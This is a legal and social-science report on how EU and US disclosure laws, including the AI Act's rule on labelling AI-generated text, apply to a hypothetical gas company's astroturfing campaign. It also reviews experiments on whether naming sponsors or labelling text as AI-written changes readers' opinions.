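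It is doubtful whether the regulation covers the 6,000 comments sent to the ministry. The regulation's definition includes delivering a message "by any means", but it applies only to advertisements disseminated in the EU, brought into the public domain or directed at EU citizens. A submission to an official may meet none of these conditions until the ministry publishes it, and a court might hesitate to call it an advertisement at all.

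Under Article 17, journalists, vetted researchers, election observers, political actors and public-interest organisations can ask a provider of political advertising services for the information it has to keep about a campaign, even an unlabelled one. The provider should answer within a month, usually free of charge, though it may give the amounts as a range. A consultancy in Sofia would have to tell a reporter who paid for the articles, whereas Matt Klink did not have to tell the Los Angeles Times who had paid for the emails about gas heaters. However, the reporter would first have to find out which consultancy to ask.

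### A campaign without a consultancy

The gas company could avoid most of these duties by doing the work itself, because the sponsor's declaration, the records and the labels all fall under the regulation's chapter on advertising services. The definition of political advertising includes in-house work, but according to the preamble this matters only for a separate chapter on using personal data to target online advertisements. If one employee used a language model to write the comments and articles, posted the comments from invented accounts and sent the articles to editors, no outside firm would have to ask for a declaration or keep a record.

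When the Commission proposed the regulation in November 2021, a company that wanted 10,000 different comments would almost certainly have hired someone to write them, so the drafters could reasonably expect a large campaign to involve a service provider. That assumption is much weaker now that language models can write the comments.

The AI company is arguably now the service provider, since its model writes the text. The regulation excludes "purely ancillary services", and the preamble gives computer services and printing as examples, if they have no direct influence on the content. A printer clearly meets that condition, but it is debatable whether a language model does. Even a ruling against the AI company would not help if the gas company ran a freely available model on its own computers.

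Bulgaria can do little to close the gap alone, because Article 4 of the EU regulation forbids member states to keep or introduce rules on the transparency of political advertising that diverge from it, even stricter ones. Unlike the foreign agents bill, the regulation mostly treats foreign and domestic sponsors alike, so it avoids the fault the Court of Justice found in Hungary's NGO law. The main exception applies in the last three months before an election or referendum, when providers may not sell related political advertising to sponsors from outside the EU, unless they are residents with the right to vote in it.

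### Platforms that no longer sell political advertising

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation applied. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a similar decision in July 2025 and ended political, electoral and social issue advertising in the EU that October. Google objected to the breadth of the definition of political advertising, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. The gas company therefore cannot buy a Facebook advertisement that opposes the rule and names the company on its label.

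A sponsor can still have the consultancy post from fake accounts, which Facebook prohibits but does not always detect. The withdrawal may push some sponsors from paid advertisements, which are easy to label, to posts that look like ordinary opinion. But Facebook's labels were already weak evidence of a sponsor, as the Bulgarian mushroom sites' advertisements showed.

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, also requires platforms to tell users that something is an advertisement, on whose behalf it is shown and who paid for it. But the act counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it, so the duty does not cover posts that the consultancy does not pay the platform to promote. The comment section of an online newspaper usually falls outside the act's rules for platforms, because it is a minor feature of the newspaper.

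A more relevant part of the act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to public debate and elections, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. A platform can comply by removing the accounts without learning who paid for them. The Commission supervises these companies directly and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for defects in its advertising archive.

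The political advertising regulation will add an EU-wide archive. Publishers will have to enter each online political advertisement, with its sponsor and cost, within 72 hours, and the largest platforms must make theirs available from the moment of publication. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a pilot version opened on 12 October 2026, and the first full version has no date yet. Once the archive works, a researcher could use it to find what the gas company had sponsored, but only the material that publishers had recognised as political advertising.

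### The AI Act's duty to label text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires a company or other body to disclose when text it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest was generated or altered by AI. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, left that date unchanged. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the amendment came into force on 27 July and extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. It also gave the makers of existing generative systems until 2 December to mark their output in a form that software can recognise.

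The duty to label text falls on the "deployer", the person or body under whose authority the AI system is used. In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explains that a company that commissions an advertising agency is not a deployer if it takes no decisions about whether or how the agency uses AI. The consultancy would thus have to label the comments, but the gas company would not have to tell readers anything. The company therefore has good reason not to ask how the consultancy works. Similarly, the American broadband companies of 2017 could say they had no direct knowledge of their contractors' fraud. A platform or newspaper that only passes on somebody else's AI text is not a deployer either.

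If the company did the work itself, it would become the deployer. It would then have to label the text but, under the advertising regulation, would probably not have to name itself as sponsor. If it hired the consultancy, it would not have to label the text but would probably have to name itself. A sponsor determined to stay hidden would do the work in-house and ignore the labelling rule, since an unlabelled comment from an invented account does not reveal who broke the law.

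The rule applies only to published text, which the guidelines define as text that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read. The 4,000 online comments qualify, but private correspondence does not. The status of the 6,000 submissions to the ministry is again uncertain. Even if the ministry posted them on its website, the consultancy could say it wrote them to persuade officials and not to inform the public. Very short texts that communicate no real knowledge, opinion or fact are also exempt.

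A resident who uses a chatbot to write her own objection does not have to label it, because the act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. Readers therefore cannot take a missing label as evidence that a person wrote the comment.

The twenty articles could also be exempt from the label if they underwent human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing them. Under the European Commission's interpretation, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, at least by checking the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough. If somebody uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

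A newspaper that properly edits the engineer's articles and takes responsibility for them meets both conditions. Its readers then see no AI label, even though a machine wrote the articles and a gas company paid for them. A good editor can confirm that the figures on heating costs are correct without finding out who the client is.

The exemption is much harder to use for the online comments. Reviewing all 4,000 at five minutes each would take one person more than eight weeks of full-time work. Under the guidelines, the public should also be able to easily find the name or function, and the contact details, of whoever holds editorial responsibility. An invented account can hardly provide these, but a front group with a website could. The front group's name would then satisfy the AI Act, and the gas company would not have to be named.

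These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The penalties are also modest for a small firm. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized businesses. A consultancy with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000, a fifth of its fee for the campaign. The political advertising regulation sets the ceiling at 6% of annual income, budget or turnover. That would be €120,000 for the consultancy but €30 million for a gas company with a turnover of €500 million, so failing to name the sponsor is a much greater financial risk.

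### Who checks in Bulgaria

The Bulgarian authorities would handle a case against the consultancy under the advertising regulation, even if the comments appeared in other countries, because responsibility falls to the state where the provider is established. Bulgaria has a weak record of enforcing disclosure rules on newspapers, but the EU rules give the authorities stronger powers. They can demand documents from sponsors as well as providers, inspect a provider's premises or have a court authorise an inspection, and publish the names of offenders.

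Different bodies oversee different parts of a campaign. On 13 June 2024, Bulgaria's government named the Communications Regulation Commission, the telecommunications regulator, as coordinator for the Digital Services Act. The regulator says it could not fully do the job until parliament passed the necessary law on 6 November 2025. By then the act had applied in full for more than 20 months. The delay had already led the European Commission to open infringement proceedings in December 2024, according to the law firm Kinstellar.

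The same law gave the Council for Electronic Media and the Commission for Personal Data Protection powers under the act. BTA's *Three Regulators Sign Coordination Rules for Implementing Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the heads of the three regulators agreed on 26 August 2026 how to coordinate their work. The advertising regulation also gives the coordinator a role, but only for platforms and other online intermediaries. For a consultancy or a newspaper, Bulgaria has to designate an authority that is independent of both the industry and political pressure. The Commission for Personal Data Protection supervises the regulation's rules on targeting.

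Enforcement of the AI Act was further behind. In BTA's *Bulgaria Still Lacks Oversight of High-Risk AI Systems*, from early 2026, the responsible ministry said it had prepared drafts on market supervision but no decision had followed. The bodies it had already listed protect fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, and do not enforce the labelling rule. By 17 June, six weeks before the rule applied, only nine of the 27 EU member states had designated both kinds of authority the act requires for supervising AI systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

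Anyone may complain to these authorities about a missing label. A complaint about a missing AI label needs evidence that a machine wrote the text, which the agency in Southern California could not establish for its 20,000 emails. If the sponsor's name is missing, the complaint needs evidence of payment instead, and an authority can demand invoices from a consultancy it suspects.

### American rules for elections, broadcasts and bots

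The gas company could probably stay anonymous if it ran the same campaign against a federal rule in the United States. The best-known American disclosure rules concern elections. Federal law requires a "paid for by" statement on advertising that expressly calls for the election or defeat of a federal candidate, on requests for campaign contributions, and on most advertising by political committees. Since March 2023, the Federal Election Commission's rules have clearly covered paid advertisements on other people's websites and apps.

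The law also covers "electioneering communications", which are television and radio advertisements that mention a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary and can reach at least 50,000 people in the relevant electorate. They are covered even if they don't tell anyone how to vote. If the gas company attacked a senator by name on television a month before she stood for re-election, it would have to identify itself. But it could run advertisements every day for a year against the rule she supports without triggering either provision, as long as they mentioned no candidate.

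Even an election disclaimer may name only an intermediary. "Paid for by Neighbours for Affordable Heat" is true if the group bought the advertisement, even if the money came from the gas company. Separate reporting rules sometimes expose a group's donors, but often only those who gave for that kind of advertising. Enforcement can also stall, because the election commission needs four votes to open an investigation. It lost its quorum in May 2025.

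Broadcasting has a stronger rule. Since the Radio Act of 1927, American stations have had to announce who paid for what they broadcast. The current version, section 317 of the Communications Act, applies whether or not an election is near. Federal Communications Commission rules require the announcement to disclose the sponsor's true identity. When an agent buys the airtime, the station must name the client instead if it knows who the client is or could find out with reasonable diligence. A radio spot by the consultancy would therefore have to name the gas company.

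The duty of reasonable diligence is limited, however. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a requirement that stations check government databases to see whether a buyer of airtime represented a foreign government. The court held that the statute obliges a station only to ask its employees and the people it deals with directly. If the consultancy lies and the station has no reason to doubt the answer, the station will announce the wrong sponsor.

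Newspapers have an older and weaker duty. A 1912 law requires publications that use the cheaper postal rate for periodicals to mark any article they were paid to print as an "advertisement", but the mark does not have to name the sponsor. They must also publish the names of their owners and principal creditors once a year, a rule that could have forced Monitor to reveal who owned and financed it. Neither requirement applies to websites.

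California's bot law, passed in 2018, would not cover the 4,000 comments. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with a person in California while hiding that it is a bot, with the aim of deceiving that person to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A campaign against a regulation has neither aim. The law also applies only to accounts whose posts are all or almost all automated, which would exclude a consultancy employee who pastes in machine-written comments by hand. It covers only websites and apps with at least ten million monthly American users. An operator covered by the law can comply by disclosing the bot, without naming the sponsor.

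### The gap for issue campaigns

Federal lobbying law does not fill the gap either. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register their clients and report what they earn from contacting officials. It does not count written comments in a public proceeding as lobbying contacts, or require firms to register merely because they organise members of the public to write. A 2007 bill would have made paid organisers of such campaigns register, but the Senate voted to remove that part. Washington State does require sponsors of large "grass roots lobbying" campaigns to report, though the requirement is aimed at campaigns about legislation.

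The omission is odd, because the Supreme Court had already accepted this kind of disclosure in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), 31 years before Senator Bentsen complained about the insurers' mail. The court upheld an earlier lobbying law by reading it narrowly, as a law about direct pressure on Congress, but it counted astroturfing ("an artificially stimulated letter campaign") as such pressure. Chief Justice Earl Warren feared that special interests would drown out the public's voice while "masquerading as proponents of the public weal".

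Other federal rules apply to particular sponsors or products. If the gas company were acting for a foreign government, the consultancy might have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Federal Trade Commission prohibits hidden payments for endorsements and fake reviews, such as praise for a gas boiler from a fake customer. Because these rules protect people who buy goods and services, they generally do not cover a fake citizen who opposes a regulation on gas boilers.

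### Anonymous leaflets and named sponsors

Congress could not copy the EU's advertising regulation unchanged, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a school tax outside a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others only the words "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required all such leaflets to carry the name and address of the person responsible, and its elections commission fined her $100.

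In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by seven votes to two. It held that an author's decision to leave out her name is a choice about the content of her work, like any other. Speakers may fear retaliation or want readers to judge the argument without prejudice, and the court cited the *Federalist Papers*, which defended the American constitution under a shared pseudonym. "Anonymity is a shield from the tyranny of the majority," Justice John Paul Stevens wrote. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that people who have to sign their names are less likely to lie.

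McIntyre's plural signature suggested more authors than there were, but nobody was paying her. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who agreed with the majority, added that states might still require speakers to identify themselves in "other, larger circumstances". The EU regulation draws a similar line. It would have exempted McIntyre because she expressed a personal opinion without payment, and it would have treated the shop's printing of extra copies for her as an ancillary service.

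The Supreme Court supported disclosure even more clearly in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), voting eight to one to uphold the duty to name the sponsor on election advertisements and report large contributions. The decision is more famous for allowing companies and unions to spend without limit on independent election advertising, which the court approved by five votes to four. The case concerned a film attacking Hillary Clinton and the advertisements for it. Citizens United, the group behind them, argued that the state could require disclosure only when an advertisement expressly told people how to vote. The court disagreed, reasoning that transparency helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages".

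The two decisions are compatible because the court weighs a disclosure duty against its purpose. Under the test it calls exacting scrutiny, the duty must be substantially related to a sufficiently important public interest. A group can also ask for an exemption if its donors would probably face threats or reprisals. This protection goes back to 1958, when the court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

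*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made the test harder to pass. California required charities that raised money there to report the names of their largest donors to the attorney general, generally those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. The state said the lists would help it detect fraud, but it rarely used them in investigations. It had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online, although it was supposed to keep them confidential. The court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for every charity, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. It held that a disclosure duty must be narrowly tailored to its purpose, although it need not be the least restrictive means.

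Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision made any reporting duty a target, and lawyers have since used it against election disclosure too, with mixed results. San Francisco requires a committee's advertisements about local ballot measures to name its largest donors and, if one of these is another committee, that committee's largest donors. A federal appeals court applied the stricter test in *No on E v. Chiu* (2023) and declined to block the rule. The ruling matters for astroturfing because the nearest donor is often another intermediary, and a rule like San Francisco's can require disclosure of the donors behind it.

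After *Bonta*, a law that made the gas company's trade association hand over all its donors' names would probably fail. Congress would have a better chance if it required paid campaigns above a certain sum to name their client on each comment or article. This requirement would not apply to unpaid writers like McIntyre, and officials could use the information while deciding on the rule. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules that informed voters in *Citizens United* and Congress in *Harriss*, but it has yet to decide whether an agency's interest in knowing who organised 10,000 comments justifies them too.

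### The gas campaign under each law

The table lists the disclosure duties for each part of the campaign. The last column covers the case where the company ran the campaign in the United States to oppose a federal rule. The radio spot is added for comparison.

| Part of the campaign | EU political advertising regulation | Article 50(4) of the AI Act | Digital Services Act | US federal law and California's bot law |
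|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 comments filed with the ministry | Doubtful, because they may not count as advertisements. | Doubtful, because they address officials rather than the public. | No duty. | No duty to name the sponsor or disclose the AI. |
| 4,000 comments from invented accounts | The consultancy must name the gas company. Facebook has no such duty. | The consultancy must label them as AI-written. | Facebook must reduce the risk from fake accounts but need not identify the sponsor. | No duty, since the campaign concerns neither a sale nor an election. |
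| Five articles that news sites are paid to run | The sites must name the gas company. | No label if somebody has properly reviewed them and takes editorial responsibility. | No duty. | A newspaper using the periodicals postal rate must mark them "advertisement". Websites have no such duty. |
| Fifteen articles offered free to editors | The consultancy must keep records, but probably nobody has to label the articles. | The same exemption applies. | No duty. | No duty. |
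| A paid radio spot | The station must name the gas company. | The rule on text does not apply. | No duty. | The station must name the gas company. |
| The comments and free articles, if the company does all the work itself | Probably no duty to name the sponsor. | The gas company must label the online comments. The articles may be exempt. | Facebook has the same duty as above. | No duty. |

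## Whether disclosure changes what readers believe

If the rules work, the gas company's name will appear above all five articles it paid for. Some readers will trust the argument less, some will not notice the name, and some will think the company is probably well informed about boiler costs. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court assumed that voters can weigh a message better when they know who is speaking. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, mostly with election advertisements, and the results depend a good deal on how readers learn about the sponsor.

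### Front groups before and after exposure

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) followed 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest for four weeks. The study used three real organisations with misleading names. The National Wetlands Coalition, sponsored by ExxonMobil among others, opposed limits on developing wetlands. Citizens for Better Medicare, backed by Merck, opposed controls on drug prices. Keep America Beautiful, backed by Pepsi-Cola, opposed regulation to reduce litter.

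All the students started out in favour of government action on the issue they read about. In the second week, 116 of them read a general warning about front groups, while the other 88 read a magazine column about foul language in politics. In the third week everyone read a press release of about 440 words from one of the front groups. In the fourth they read a news story of similar length that revealed the group's purpose and named its corporate sponsor. Their average support for government action, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

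| | At the start | After the press release | After the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning (88 students) | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Warning (116 students) | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |

Across all students, support fell from 5.57 to 5.31 and then recovered to 5.52. The average looks like a nearly full recovery because the warned students ended up above their starting point. Students who had no warning, like most people who come across a front group, lost 0.38 points and regained only 0.14, or a little over a third, though that fraction is rough because the groups were small. Given the two rows, Pfau and colleagues' conclusion that exposing a front group "totally negates" its influence seems too strong.

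The news story did more damage to the organisations. On the same kind of scale, the front groups' reputation rose from 4.57 to 4.87 after the press release, then fell to 3.94. The reputation of the companies behind them fell from 5.08 at the start to 4.55. A sponsor exposed by a journalist may therefore lose some of its reputation but keep part of the change in opinion it paid for.

Every group in the experiment read at least one of the texts, so some of the change in opinion might have happened without them. Pfau and colleagues also warn that students' opinions are unusually changeable, and that people read more attentively in an experiment than at home. A more important limit for disclosure rules is that nobody read the same press release under the company's own name, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hiding the sponsor from the effect of the arguments.

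### Comments that make an opinion look popular

Unlike a front group, which speaks as one organization, the forty letters about the quarry were meant to look like the views of forty people. In *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl tested whether fake comments change what readers think other people believe. The comments were about issues such as Russia's ally Syria and the manipulation of the 2016 American presidential election. A few comments were enough to shift readers' impression of public opinion in the intended direction.

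A campaign can succeed this way without changing anyone's mind. A councillor who still dislikes the quarry may vote for it if she thinks the town wants it. Experiments that measure only readers' own opinions would miss this effect.

In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) report a study with 2,353 participants. They showed people pro-Russian comments and measured the readers' own opinions and how certain they were of them.

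Both studies also tested warning people beforehand. Psychologists call this inoculation, because readers first meet a weakened form of the argument together with an answer to it. A warning can rebut the exact claims a campaign will make, or it can describe the campaign's general methods. Pfau and colleagues used a general warning, which helped modestly. Zerback and Töpfl tried three kinds of warning and found that only the rebuttal of the same claims worked, and only for a short time. To protect readers this way, someone has to know in advance what the fake comments will say.

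Boman (2023), in *Protecting Against Disinformation*, is more optimistic. In an online experiment with 534 people, warning them before an astroturf attack worked better than not responding to it, which is the common public relations advice. The result is useful to an organisation that expects an attack, but it provides little evidence on whether naming the sponsor would have worked as well as the warning.

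### The donors behind an attack advertisement

American researchers have come closer to testing sponsor disclosure itself. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people an attack advertisement from an unknown group and varied the amount and format of information about the interests behind it. Participants who saw information about the donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate, so the advertisement was less effective when donors were disclosed.

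Disclosing a group's donors made its political attack ad less effective, but the ad lost even more of its effect when participants read a news article saying that the group kept its donors secret, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). Dowling and Wichowsky thought this might be one reason several corporations had stopped making political contributions or begun to disclose them voluntarily.

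Heather Gerken, a law professor at Yale, had a simple idea for using this reaction. A group that hides its donors would have to say so in its advertisements. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, tested the proposal with 2,020 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants read about an invented election for a state senate and then watched a professionally made advertisement attacking the incumbent, Mike Erickson. They saw one of several endings, including these five:

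| Ending of the advertisement | Effect on the damage to Erickson's rating |
|---|---|
| No disclaimer | The comparison for the others. |
| "Paid for by USA Forward", an invented group | No significant difference. |
| The same, adding that the group does not disclose its donors | Generally ineffective in reducing the damage. |
| The same, naming four large donors and the sums they gave | Somewhat less damage, but the difference was not significant. |
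| "Paid for and approved by" Erickson's opponent | Significantly less damage. |

Erickson lost more than one point on a five-point scale with every ending. Only 16% of participants said they would vote for him. His support was higher among those who saw the donors' names than among those who read that the group hid them, but again not significantly higher than among those who saw no disclaimer.

Dowling and colleagues nevertheless consider naming the top donors a promising reform, partly because two earlier studies had found that such information weakens a group's advertising. This view is more favourable than their own figures justify. They acknowledge that the advertisement attacked "special interests", which may have made all viewers think about money, whichever ending they saw.

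The donors in the experiment were also invented. A viewer who learns that Telanova Technologies gave $1.1 million knows that somebody rich paid for the advertisement, but not what the company wanted. Readers who see the gas company's name on an article against a limit on gas connections can recognize the motive at once, so disclosure might have a stronger effect in campaigns about regulations, though these experiments did not measure that.

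On secrecy, people reacted strongly to a news article about hidden donors but hardly at all to a clause in a disclaimer. Dowling and colleagues suggest that the clause may be too subtle for an average voter. This would fit the 2013 evidence that format matters, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

A study by the political scientist David Primo is less favourable to disclosure. He divided more than 1,000 registered Florida voters into three groups, gave each group different material and asked their position on a hypothetical ballot issue. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes disclosure rules, says the study shows that disclosure "does little to inform voters" while burdening people who want to take part in the debate. Primo did the work for the Institute for Justice, which shares that view. His study still deserves attention, because a ballot issue is more like a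 dispute over a regulation than a race between two candidates is.

### Neutral names and small print

*Reading the Fine Print*, a study of issue advertising, explains why groups choose names like "Californians Against Higher Taxes". Such a name suggests a grassroots movement, and a group that exists only for one campaign has no record to make voters suspicious.

Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Online political adverts*, tested whether people in Britain respond differently to a political advertisement when it carries a neutral name instead of a party's. They took three real Facebook advertisements, about climate change, sex education and shipbuilding, and made versions attributed to Labour, the Conservatives or a seemingly independent group such as "Atmospheric Rescue". Labour and Conservative supporters rated how interesting and trustworthy each advertisement was, and whether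 they would click on it.

In the first experiment, whose main analysis covered 201 people, participants trusted an advertisement about one point more on a seven-point scale when it carried their own party's name than when it carried the opposing party's. They also trusted it more with an independent group's name than with the opposing party's, but the difference was smaller. The researchers registered their predictions in advance for a second experiment with 404 people, which found the same pattern with smaller differences.

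The shipbuilding advertisement was a real example of the problem, because the group behind it, Keep Britain Afloat, was connected to the trade union Unite and, through it, to the Labour Party. In the first experiment, Conservative supporters trusted the advertisement as much under that group's name as under their own party's, and more than under Labour's. The climate advertisement showed no such advantage among Conservatives, so a neutral name does not always help.

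Stafford and colleagues then tested whether small print would correct the impression. Another 1,108 people saw the same advertisements under the independent groups' names, plus small print giving the name and address of the promoter and the body behind it. This time, participants' responses showed no statistically significant difference between small print naming their own party and small print naming the opposing one. The only reliable effects were that participants found an advertisement more interesting and more trustworthy when the small print named an unknown group than when it named the party they opposed.

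These differences were small, and participants rated the advertisements, not the policies, so the experiments do not show that anyone changed their mind about shipbuilding. But readers responded to a party's name when it appeared as the account name and logo, and barely responded when it appeared in the line below. That is discouraging for a rule that lets sponsors identify themselves in small print.

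Many people may not see disclosure lines. *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness* (Van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which nearly half of online news readers could not identify the source of news they had reached through social media. It also cites a 2021 experiment by Dobber and colleagues, which found that many users did not notice labels on online political advertisements and that the labels had modest effects on understanding and attitudes. An average over everyone shown a label will therefore understate its effect on those who read it.

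### When readers know the sender's interests

Van Gils and colleagues avoided the problem of unnoticed labels by testing disclosure in a game played for money. In each round, a participant playing an interest group learned which of two situations was real and sent true or false messages about it to three voters. Each voter's best vote depended on the situation. Two voters formed a majority and the third was a minority with opposite interests. The interest group shared the interests of either the majority or the minority.

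The experiment involved 432 people in a Vienna laboratory, including 144 in the main comparison. At first the voters did not know whose side the interest group was on, and the group could send different messages to the majority and the minority. In some sessions, the researchers later disclosed the group's interests.

Without disclosure, majority voters could not tell whether a sender shared their interests. They acted as though a message was true about 74% of the time when the sender did and 77% of the time when it did not. Disclosure raised the first figure to about 91% and lowered the second to about 42%. When the sender did not share their interests, disclosure also reduced the share of votes they cast against their own interests from about 43% to 21%.

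This result shows a problem with many of the other experiments, where disclosure counts as a success if it makes the message less persuasive. A good disclosure rule should make some messages more persuasive. A tenant who wants to keep her gas boiler might, perhaps rightly, trust the gas company's article more once she knows who paid for it.

However, the game tested disclosure under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers truthfully told the voters which interests the sender had, while a real reader sees a company's name and has to work out its motive. The participants had also practised, since the analysis covers only the last twenty of every forty rounds. And the voters met one sender at a time rather than a crowd of invented residents.

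Disclosure might also affect senders. Van Gils and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which disclosure made senders more dishonest, possibly because people who have admitted a conflict of interest feel free to exploit it. In their own game, disclosure did not make the interest groups significantly less truthful to anyone, and the groups on the minority's side became more truthful to the minority voter.

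### AI labels and changes of opinion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers discount an argument when they know a machine wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes or importing medicines. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all four messages, and the researchers had corrected factual errors. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no information about the author.

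Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message, and their support moved by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference to this effect, raising it by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the label weakened the messages at all, it probably did so by less than two points. It also had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

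Of the participants shown the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message. The messages moved opinion 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human expert label, a difference that could easily be chance. Among older participants, the gap was about three points and statistically significant. Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison between the AI label and no label more relevant to the law, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabeled.

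The average shift is good evidence that a single AI-written text can be persuasive, but it probably overstates how persuasive. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views. They asked the same question twice in one sitting, and some people may have changed their answer because they guessed what the study was about. The researchers also didn't check whether the change lasted. However, the effect could be larger in other settings, because GPT-4o is a model from 2024 and each participant read only one message, with no chance to argue back.

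Earlier results on labels were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such experiments, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI rather than a human, especially when the human was presented as an expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, less when they knew the source than when the messages seemed to come from health authorities. But in a third, the label made people think the source was less competent without changing how they rated its advice or whether they intended to use it. The survey also covers a study in which people were more willing to follow a language model's advice than a lawyer's, as long as they did not know which was which.

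Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. A person can call an argument unpersuasive because a machine wrote it and still change their opinion after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages do not reliably predict whether the messages change their minds, so they measured the change itself.

### Why the AI result does not settle the case for naming sponsors

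Despite this null result, naming the gas company could still change what readers believe, because the two labels give readers different reasons for doubt. If readers learn that a gas company ordered an argument, they have a reason to ask which facts are missing. Learning that a language model wrote a sound, well-documented argument tells them little about whether it is one-sided, since the model has no commercial interest in gas, and particularly if the label describes the model as an expert.

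Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages may have stayed persuasive despite the label because they relied on evidence and logic, which people find credible from almost any source. They expect a label to weaken a personal, human-sounding appeal more. Astroturf comments often make such appeals. For example, a letter from a supposed grandmother who fears a cold winter loses its point if readers learn that no grandmother wrote it.

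The experiment also used single messages, so it could not measure how labels affect a campaign that uses many messages to fake public support. Forty letters labelled as AI-generated might persuade a councillor that the arguments for the quarry are good without convincing her that forty residents hold those views. The labels would then have worked against the astroturfing, even though her opinion of the quarry changed as much as it would have without them.

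None of this proves that naming sponsors works. In a fair test, researchers would show each participant several AI-written comments at once, keeping the text the same but varying whether the gas company was named and whether the comments carried an AI label. They would then ask participants whether they supported the rule, how many residents they thought opposed it, and who was behind the comments. Gallegos and colleagues varied only the supposed author and asked about support, while Dowling and colleagues varied the sponsor of a conventional advertisement. Combining their results to predict the effect of both labels would be guesswork, because a reader who sees both may react to only one.

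### What readers make of a missing label

A labelling rule could also change how people read unlabelled text. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of participants who were told nothing about the author thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. These participants had not seen a labelled message for comparison. If honest publishers began to label their AI text, readers might reasonably take a missing label as a sign of a human author, and anyone who ignored the rule would benefit.

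This might not matter much for a single argument, since the messages were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to a human or a machine. It could matter more for a campaign that relies on appearing to have many supporters, because forty unlabelled letters would look more like the work of forty people. Gallegos and colleagues did not test either possibility.

Uninformative sponsor labels carry a similar risk. In the British experiment on small print, participants trusted advertisements most when the small print named an unknown group. Stafford and colleagues warn that campaigners could use such labels to launder their identities. Every version had small print, so the experiment did not test whether an uninformative disclosure is worse than none. In the American experiment, "Paid for by USA Forward" did no better or worse than no disclosure. A rule that lets sponsors give only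 the name of a front group would at best do nothing for ordinary readers, and it would let those sponsors claim to have been open.

### Journalists, officials and rivals

Disclosure has justifications beyond its effect on ordinary readers. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure* explains that in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted three reasons for disclosing contributions to candidates: it helps voters judge a candidate, deters corruption, and makes it possible to detect violations of other rules. Philanthropy Roundtable, which is sceptical of compulsory disclosure, examines the first reason, but experiments with readers cannot refute the other two.

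According to Stafford and colleagues, Britain's Electoral Commission also defends small print partly because it helps the police, prosecutors and the commission itself enforce spending rules. For that purpose, it does not matter if most readers scroll past the name, because an investigator needs to find it only once.

The same is true of a reporter. In studies by Pfau and colleagues and by Dowling and Wichowsky, participants reacted clearly to a news story about a hidden interest, whereas the disclaimers tested in 2016 mostly had weak effects. A disclosure line that few people notice could therefore still reach the public if a journalist writes about it. Competitors also have a reason to look. A heat pump manufacturer, for example, would gladly tell the energy ministry who had paid for the articles against the ministry's rule.

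The experiments also largely leave out officials. Their participants were students, online workers and ordinary voters, who had little reason to study a disclaimer. A member of an air quality board who has to interpret 20,000 emails has good reason to look for the sponsor's name, and staff who can look for her. But she might already have guessed the sponsor, in which case the name would change little. Results from Mechanical Turk workers can't show which is more likely.

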